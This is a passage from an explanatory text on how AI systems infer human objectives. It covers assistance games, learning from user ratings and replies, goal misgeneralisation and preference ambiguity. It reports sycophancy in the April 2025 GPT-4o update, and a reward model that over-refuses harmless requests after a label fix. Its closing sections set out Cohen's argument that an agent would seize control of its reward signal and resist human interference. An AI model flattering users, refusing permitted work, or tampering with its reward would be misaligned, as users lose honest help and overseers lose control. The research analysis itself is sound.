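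The robot interprets the overseer's actions by Bayes' rule, using a model of her behaviour as the feedback model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what an assistant learns from one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. Suppose the overseer fills the kettle and ignores the dirty table. If she always does the most important job herself, this is evidence that she cares more about coffee than about a clean table. But if she leaves tidying to the robot whenever it is in the room, she would have ignored the table even if she cared more about having it clean.

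### Learning to read a partner

An assistant can learn such habits from experience with many tasks, much as a robot can learn what a signal means from tasks it already understands. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained two programs together, an assistant and a *principal* that stands in for the person. They moved around a 25-square grid with ten objects of two kinds. Collecting an object of the right kind earned both of them 1 point, and collecting the wrong kind lost them both 1 point. Only the principal knew which kind was right. The researchers updated the programs with these rewards only between games, so during a game the assistant had to rely on what it saw the principal do.

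The table shows the average score over ten steps on tasks the programs weren't trained on. In one version, the pair lost 0.4 points every time the principal moved.

| Players | Moving is free | Principal's moves lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and assistant that knows the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

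When the principal's moves lost points, the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. In one game, it worked out the right kind of object from the principal staying still. The stillness was informative, like a trainer's silence, because the assistant had learned when the principal would otherwise have moved.

In another experiment, each program could see only the squares next to it, and the assistant knew the goal in half of the games. When it didn't know the goal, it learned to request it by moving into the principal's view. The principal learned to respond by going to look at the object, then taking one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

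Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with ten volunteers, who had to collect either lemons or plums. The volunteers averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, while the two programs together scored 4.6. In 12% of games with a volunteer, the assistant inferred the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average was 4.7, so the assistant coordinated well with people when it inferred the right fruit. It made mistakes because it had learned the habits of one partner. In an earlier experiment, for example, each pair of programs always moved in the same direction at the start, but the direction differed from pair to pair. The researchers suggest training an assistant with many partners.

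### Building a house from an unseen plan

The assistant in that study chose between only two goals. Laidlaw and colleagues designed a much harder test in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

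PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, hardly helped. Most of its early attempts were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

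AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A planner uses both predictions to simulate the results of each possible action. If the network predicts a 70% chance that a position needs a wooden block, placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, placing one loses 0.2 points, so the assistant does better by waiting until the person reveals more of the plan.

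The researchers compared this assistant with two others, whose training was modelled on that of today's AI assistants. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person on houses they hadn't seen in training.

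| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen volunteers then each built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks of the extra row, it removed the rest.

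Much of this success depends on good prior knowledge. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and the planner could calculate exactly how each action would change the blocks. If someone wanted to build a bridge instead, the planner might add many unwanted walls that they would have to remove.

### Choosing a model of the person

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated person, so it also depends on how realistic the simulation is. The table shows four of the eight models of human builders that Laidlaw and colleagues compared. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

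| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Maximises reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded builders | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates recorded builders and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The two reward-maximising models built much faster than real people. An assistant trained with one of them learns to expect every action to be an efficient step towards the goal, so it may read too much into a detour or a misplaced block. When the researchers paired each assistant with all eight models, the assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. This matters because RLSP and many other methods use a formula for choosing among options that also assumes people maximise reward, with some randomness.

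The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning. The recordings for these models covered only 18 building sessions by five people. The researchers had shown these people the building plan, so the researchers knew the goal behind every recorded action. This knowledge was essential because a person's wishes can't be distinguished from their mistakes by behaviour alone, however much of it is recorded.

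### Waiting, asking or acting

An assistant that understands people well still has to decide when it knows enough to help. *MindZero* (2026) describes a task in which a helper watches someone who wants to join two blocks of particular colours. The helper saves the person little time if it waits until the goal is obvious, but if it commits too early and guesses wrong, it gets in the way and has to change its plan.

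An assistant can also ask the user clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a language model as an assistance game. Its method, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request and simulates how the user would reply to a question under each one. It asks only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus the user's time and effort, is greater than the value of acting at once.

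Suppose "get rid of these papers" is equally likely to mean putting them in a drawer or shredding them. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and each question the user has to answer or correction they have to make subtracts 0.2. Asking first is worth 0.8. Shredding the papers at once is worth 0.5, because it is wrong half the time and can't be undone. Putting them in the drawer is worth 0.9, because it is right half the time, and otherwise the user can correct the assistant, which then shreds them. The assistant should therefore put the papers in the drawer without asking.

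On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering test, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not the questions would have helped. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made sure REVOIR's model of the user differed from the simulated users in the tests. But both were language models, and real people may be less cooperative or less clear.

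The theory of assistance games also depends on how the person behaves. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for games that the same pair plays repeatedly. The benchmark is about 63% of the total reward that the best pair of policies would have earned over T rounds. Any shortfall from this benchmark grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall per round takes up to 16 times as many rounds. If both players can see the same random numbers, the exponent falls to 1/2 and four times as many rounds are enough. The assistant can use any of a wide range of standard learning methods, but the person has to follow a particular algorithm, and few people would choose their actions that way in everyday life.

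## Chat assistants that learn from rare ratings and users' replies

A chat assistant's users are its overseers, but most of them are using it for their own purposes, not trying to teach it anything. A few rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company that trains the assistant has to decide what to infer from those ratings, from users' later messages, and from users who don't respond at all.

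### Who rates an answer, and when

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's general chatbot add a heart to about 0.1% of its answers.

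At such low rates, the company learns almost nothing from a missing rating. It can still compare how often different kinds of answer get hearts, but the differences may partly reflect how readily people react to each kind, not just how much they like it. Suppose clear explanations delight 40% of readers, and one delighted reader in 1,000 adds a heart. Warm goodbyes delight only 10%, but one in 50 of those readers adds a heart. If equal numbers of people read each, the goodbyes get five times as many hearts. Han and colleagues saw a pattern of this sort, with hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the chatbot. People often used hearts to end a conversation on a warm note.

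The people who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 people in May 2023 to learn about ChatGPT users who submit feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men, though these figures may reflect the fact that the researchers recruited partly through AI forums. They also argue that the feedback buttons encourage quick, individual verdicts on single answers and discourage discussion among users. The buttons give users no way to object as a group to how the assistant treats a topic.

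A rating also records how the user felt about an answer at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Someone who acts on bad advice may regret it weeks later, but has little reason to go back and change the rating.

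### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update to its GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The new model was *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

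OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

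Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 towards flattery. The candid answer leads by 0.25 after one change and by 0.1 after two. After all three, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training makes it more common. Testing each change separately would not reveal this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

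Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test. Such a test gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and a model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on those.

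Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if its metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial phase for volunteers, and weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

Meta's work with hearts is better evidence of the effect of such a signal, because Han and colleagues compared models that differed only in the weight given to it. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the model received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline model. With a weight of 0.3, it received 28% more, but its helpfulness score fell further. Safety scores fell at both weights. The answers became more cheerful, and when the researchers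 optimized too strongly for hearts, the model repeatedly added endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. More data on hearts would therefore not have fixed the problem, which came from treating hearts as the objective. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users rarely give a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

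### What a reply reveals

Users give feedback far more often in their next messages than through ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in the developers' messages. It found some in about 8% of them (about 7% negative and 1% positive), over 13 times the share of answers that received ratings. A user who rephrases a request also implies that the last answer failed, even if they sound calm.

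Estimates of how much feedback users' replies contain depend on what counts as feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Among messages that followed an answer, about 43% tried the same request again, usually with some correction or added detail, and under 2% were praise. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled the same collection and classed 17% of follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neutral. Much of the gap between 43% and 17% probably comes from users who refine a request, which they may do because the answer missed the point or because a good answer gave them a better idea of what to ask for.

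Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether a model could improve from users' replies alone. They reasoned that a model that is bad at a task may still be able to tell when it has failed, just as people can recognise "no, not that one" as a complaint without knowing which one is right.

In their game, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in writing, often one or two at a time, and the model selects shapes. They have 20 turns to end up with exactly the right set. After each round of about 330 games, the original model labels each selection positive or negative based on what the person wrote next. The researchers then train a new version on the positive selections, and that version plays the next round.

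The share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, compared with 100% for pairs of people. To check whether people had improved by learning how to describe shapes to a model, the researchers brought back the first version of the model at the end. It won 33% of its games, which rules out people's learning as the main cause of the rise.

Training on the negative labels as well gave worse results. A negative label discourages one of a great many possible selections and doesn't show which was right. This is a problem for chat assistants because most of the feedback in users' replies is negative.

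The game also suited the method unusually well because the players knew the right answer, saw at once what the model had selected, and had to keep writing until the game ended. Someone who asks an assistant about a medical symptom may meet none of these conditions.

### Whether replies improve training

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less success with ordinary conversations. The researchers took requests whose first answers drew complaints, and had a stronger model write new answers, either from scratch or using the complaint. They trained smaller models on these new answers. The table shows the scores of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, when the training requests came from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions written for testing, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

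| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state explicitly what they want in the WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

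Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise an assistant for answering requests it should have refused. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to answer such requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its benefits. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by cutting the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers with or without a user's comment on the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one.

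The researchers then took the cases where the large model had fixed the error only when given the comment, and asked another language model which version was better. It chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. For complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, but this is less reliable because the automated check of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators.

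This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a comment helps fix the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues measured whether training on comments improves answers to other people's requests. A language model graded both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, but a flaw in its grading could explain their results only if it lowered the scores on WildBench and not those on MT-Bench.

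Complaints are difficult to learn from partly because many express one person's wishes. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Other people who ask for a pasta recipe may want one with cheese. The researchers' classifier labeled only 48% of the complaints in real conversations as ones that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

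Peng and colleagues show that a few misleading complaints can strongly affect a reward model. They extracted 186,000 answers with feedback from WildChat and trained reward models on them. Some users had complained about correct refusals, so the researchers fixed 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. The fix raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favor refusals too often. When the request was harmless, the model's preference for the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%.

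### Learning what one user wants

If many complaints are personal, an assistant could use them to adapt to the person who made them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, present a method that can do this without sorting replies into good and bad. After the user replies, the model looks at the original request again, this time with the reply as a hint, and works out how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. The training signal for each word is

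ln( P(word | request, reply) / P(word | request) )

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model writes "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only yes or no. If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal for that word is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If she had moved on to another topic instead, the probabilities would barely change and the model would learn almost nothing. Because the language model serves as its own feedback model, the method works only as well as the model interprets replies.

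The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With conversations picked at random, it rose to 50.7%, and performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly.

The gains from personalisation were much larger. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's taste suddenly reversed, the model soon adapted. But language models played both the user and the judge, and a simulated user who always replies and has one fixed taste is easier to learn from than a person. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

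Jin and colleagues extend personalisation to requests where the user never replied to the assistant's answer. They have a language model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations. For each of these requests, the assistant writes 64 answers and a reward model scores them using the summary. The assistant is then trained to prefer the best answer to the worst. This infers the missing reward from the user's other conversations, and it can go wrong when their preferences vary by subject. Some WildChat users, for example, wanted step-by-step reasoning in maths but quick takeaways in everyday advice.

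### Users who leave without replying

Most methods drop the answers that got no reply. About a third of the conversations with Google's coding assistant contained only one message from the developer. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out around 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in their filtered collection because the user never replied, and Chen and colleagues excluded the last selection in every game.

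A user may leave a conversation because she got what she needed or because she gave up. As with silent trainers, the learner has to know the person's habits to tell which, but a user who has left gives no further evidence of them.

Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Many other things affect whether people return to a tool, so a user's departure is weak evidence that any particular answer was bad.

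*Learning through Discernment* suggests what can happen when a model misreads a user's departure or ignores it. In its experiments, a small model did shopping tasks for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts that seemed, from their reactions, to have succeeded. One version took polite thanks from users who were giving up as a sign of success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. Another version learned only from clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. After that, its training examples were still accurate but too few, and by day 60 it was doing no better than a model that judged its own work.

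Users' replies can't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had carried out their requests. The program that read their reactions interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is appealing because later evidence could correct some of these errors, but that evidence is hard to collect. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, but they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a model's answers. People may also come back because they have grown dependent on the assistant. A company could instead ask a random sample of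 users, some days later, how the advice turned out. That sample would include people who had stopped using the assistant without giving feedback, though some of them would ignore the question too.

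## When the same rewards fit two different objectives

Asking users a few days later how the advice turned out helps because it collects a new kind of evidence. More of the same evidence may not change an agent's beliefs about which objective is correct. The rewards didn't change the beliefs of the robot that tidied and made coffee every morning, because each reward was equally likely under both objectives.

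### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed what a trained agent may do when two objectives that fit the same training rewards later require different actions. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

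The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong objective. Unlike the reward function whose designer forgot about lava, this one was correct throughout.

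To distinguish this failure from plain incompetence, the researchers compared how well an agent's behaviour was explained by the pursuit of a goal and by a fixed set of reactions. On a small grid, they put the probability of goal pursuit above 99.9% for a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

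The coin had always been next to a wall, so the rewards fit "reach the wall" as well as "go right" and "get the coin". When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin didn't noticeably change them. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different objectives from the same rewards, and neither objective was to get the coin.

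Which objective an agent learns depends partly on what its network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its rewards had not favoured colour over shape. An agent is also more likely to learn an objective that is rewarded more often. In one game, an agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained with few keys and many chests. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

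### How much variety helps

In CoinRun, a small but steady difference in reward was enough to change which objective the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in testing. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward during this training. If it ran into half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it would miss the coin in only about 1% of levels.

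*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere in testing. But the variety an agent needs differs between tasks. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in or near the top right corner. The agent kept using that location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

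Later work also shows that a success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end didn't seek out the coin, but still got it in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

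These early results from small networks that learned a single game from scratch show that agents can learn the wrong objective from correct rewards. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in larger systems. The agents had also stopped learning by the time the coin moved. An agent that was still learning from rewards could have touched a coin in the middle of a level and learned how much reward it gave.

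### Wishes and errors

Moving the coin helps because the two objectives then call for different behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no change of surroundings can remove. It affects agents that learn what a person wants from her behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wishes into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy:

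p(R) = π

Like a feedback model, the planner connects what she wants to what the robot sees. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, but still has to work out R.

Suppose an overseer makes coffee at 8 a.m. and again at 10 p.m., then sleeps badly. The table gives four accounts of her behaviour.

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What the robot should do at 10 p.m. |
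|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Coffee at both times | Takes what she wants most | Make coffee |
| Reversed | No coffee at either time | Takes what she wants least | Keep coffee away from her |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |
| Human | Coffee in the morning, sleep at night | Chooses well in the morning, gives in to a craving at night | Offer a drink without caffeine |

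All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching the overseer for longer can't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. If all of them remain possible, then whatever the robot does, it will fall short of the best result under at least one of them by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

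Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every account must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The first three accounts come close to this minimum. The rational one, for example, adds little more than the instruction "she wants whatever she does".

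The human account also has to specify which cups of coffee are mistakes and when the person gives in to the craving. For a real person, this would take a lot of information. In one experiment the researchers cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's errors would have to include the size of every such bias. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so an account that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely.

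Preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule out the reversed version of an account either. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner turns "she seeks what she wants" into "she seeks what she doesn't want", and this adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The researchers prove that the odd accounts are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a sensible account must be longer, and point out in support that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple formula for it.

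This ambiguity is a problem for the robot, even though a similar one can be harmless in physics. A physicist who only wants to predict could reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, and the predictions would stay the same. The robot has to separate the overseer's wishes from her errors in order to act on the wishes, so the reversal changes what it does.

### Modest assumptions about people

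People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few, with enough data, would let a robot infer the rest.

In the coffee example, the robot needs more than one assumption to reach the human account. If it assumes that people usually choose what they want, it can dismiss the reversed and indifferent accounts. But the rational account fits that assumption perfectly, so the robot would make coffee at 10 p.m. It might also assume that her complaints about sleeping badly are sincere and count for more than her choice the night before. Without that second assumption, the robot could explain the complaints by supposing that she likes complaining.

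Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a person's decision process as another possible source of evidence. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that his may be stronger. If she stays in the game, she may want to win money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob's behaviour, but they would first need to know which parts of her reasoning represented the odds and which represented Bob.

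The house-building study gives some practical support to the reply that modest assumptions are enough. The researchers could learn builders' mistakes by assuming that people wanted to build the house in their plan. But an assistant in someone's home would have to make assumptions about wishes nobody has written down, and a wrong assumption could lead it to infer the wrong objective with high confidence.

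Inferring objectives is harder still if the agent can influence the person. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert. They may want the product, or the advert may have overridden their wishes, and the sales figures fit both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent may gain by manipulating people even if it thinks the first account is very unlikely. This can happen if the new wishes are much easier to satisfy than the old ones.

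### Two readings of one signal

An agent may also be able to influence its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never be sure whether a reward matters because of what it reports or because of the report itself. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

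His example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, which removes the usual problem of a badly chosen reward. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can interpret its past rewards as the number on the box (the *distal* interpretation) or as the number the camera reads (the *proximal* interpretation). Both interpretations fit every reward as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The same applies to an overseer who types in ratings, since the reward could depend on her satisfaction or on what reaches the computer.

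The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks an agent must do this to succeed at unfamiliar tasks.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth having.
3. It doesn't consider the proximal reading far less plausible than the distal one from the start.
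4. It can test the two readings at little cost.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over the signal, despite human opposition.
6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents, it probably will.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test in which the camera is shown a different number from the one on the box. The conclusion that the agent would intervene in the signal depends on this test having only one possible result. The reward will match what the camera records, because the camera supplies it. The agent then rejects the distal reading, even though its overseer intended it. To maximise its reward from then on, the agent has reason to control what the camera records and to stop anyone from interfering. The last two assumptions make this incentive disastrous for people. Without them, Cohen expects that the agent would avoid anything that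 looked bad, because its overseers would shut it down.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on the probability q it assigns to the proximal reading and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of 0.8 a day on either reading. Controlling the signal would earn 1 a day if the proximal reading is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the test takes a day, during which the agent earns nothing. The test is then worthwhile if more than 4/q days remain afterwards. That is 8 days if q is 0.5, 400 days if q is 0.01, and about 11 million years if q is one in a billion.

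The third assumption therefore needs the closest examination, and Cohen accepts that it fails for some agents. For a chess program, "winning earns a reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and scores the result, so the program would have no reason to test the second theory. But an agent that works in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people, so the proximal reading adds little complexity.

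More training data may not solve the problem. The overseer could cover the camera now and then, and press a button to tell the agent that the reward doesn't count. Cohen points out that these examples would also fit a slightly longer proximal reading, in which the reward is what the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. Many such exceptions might eventually make the proximal reading too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

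Cohen thinks the CoinRun agent misgeneralised its goal because it was not open-minded enough. A better agent, in his view, would try the more plausible objective and switch to another if it received no reward. Such testing would lead the agent to the coin, as the designer wants. But the problem is harder when one possible objective is the reward signal itself, because the same willingness to test then leads the agent away from what the overseer wants.

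### Ways to avoid the conclusion

One way to avoid this is to make the agent *myopic*, so that it considers only near-term rewards. In the example above, an agent that counted only the next five days would never run the test, however plausible it found the proximal reading. Such an agent is less useful for long projects. Cohen's version seals the agent in a room with a human operator and has it consider only rewards it receives before the operator leaves. It might still mislead the operator, but it would have no reason to influence anything after that.

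Another approach is to make the agent pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible world model predicts. In the example, the worst case is worth 0 for controlling the signal and 0.8 for ordinary work, so the agent keeps working and never runs the test. When every option looks bad, the agent lets a human mentor act instead. Its safety depends on keeping the distal reading among the models it considers. It may also miss good opportunities, like the robot that avoided unfamiliar ground.

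An agent can also imitate people instead of maximising a reward. Cohen prefers this option, since no human has ever taken over the world and a good imitator wouldn't either. *Quantilisation* is a compromise between the two, in which the agent chooses only from the best actions a person might take, for instance the best tenth. But an imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, so it gives strange actions a small probability. If the agent chooses only from the best trillionth, most of the remaining actions may be these strange ones.

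Inferring the objective from human behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity. The agent sees a person's actions through a recording device. She may have acted to achieve something in the world, or to get such actions recorded, and both purposes fit the recording. Cohen thinks an agent might find the second purpose less plausible than the proximal reading of a reward. The agent would still have to distinguish what she wants from the mistakes she makes.

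Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what it should value. This is the same change of view as in inverse reward design. It isn't enough by itself, because high numbers also support the objective "she wants high numbers to reach the computer." Everitt and Hutter therefore also restrict the agent's actions. They define the restriction in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every way of interfering with the signal.

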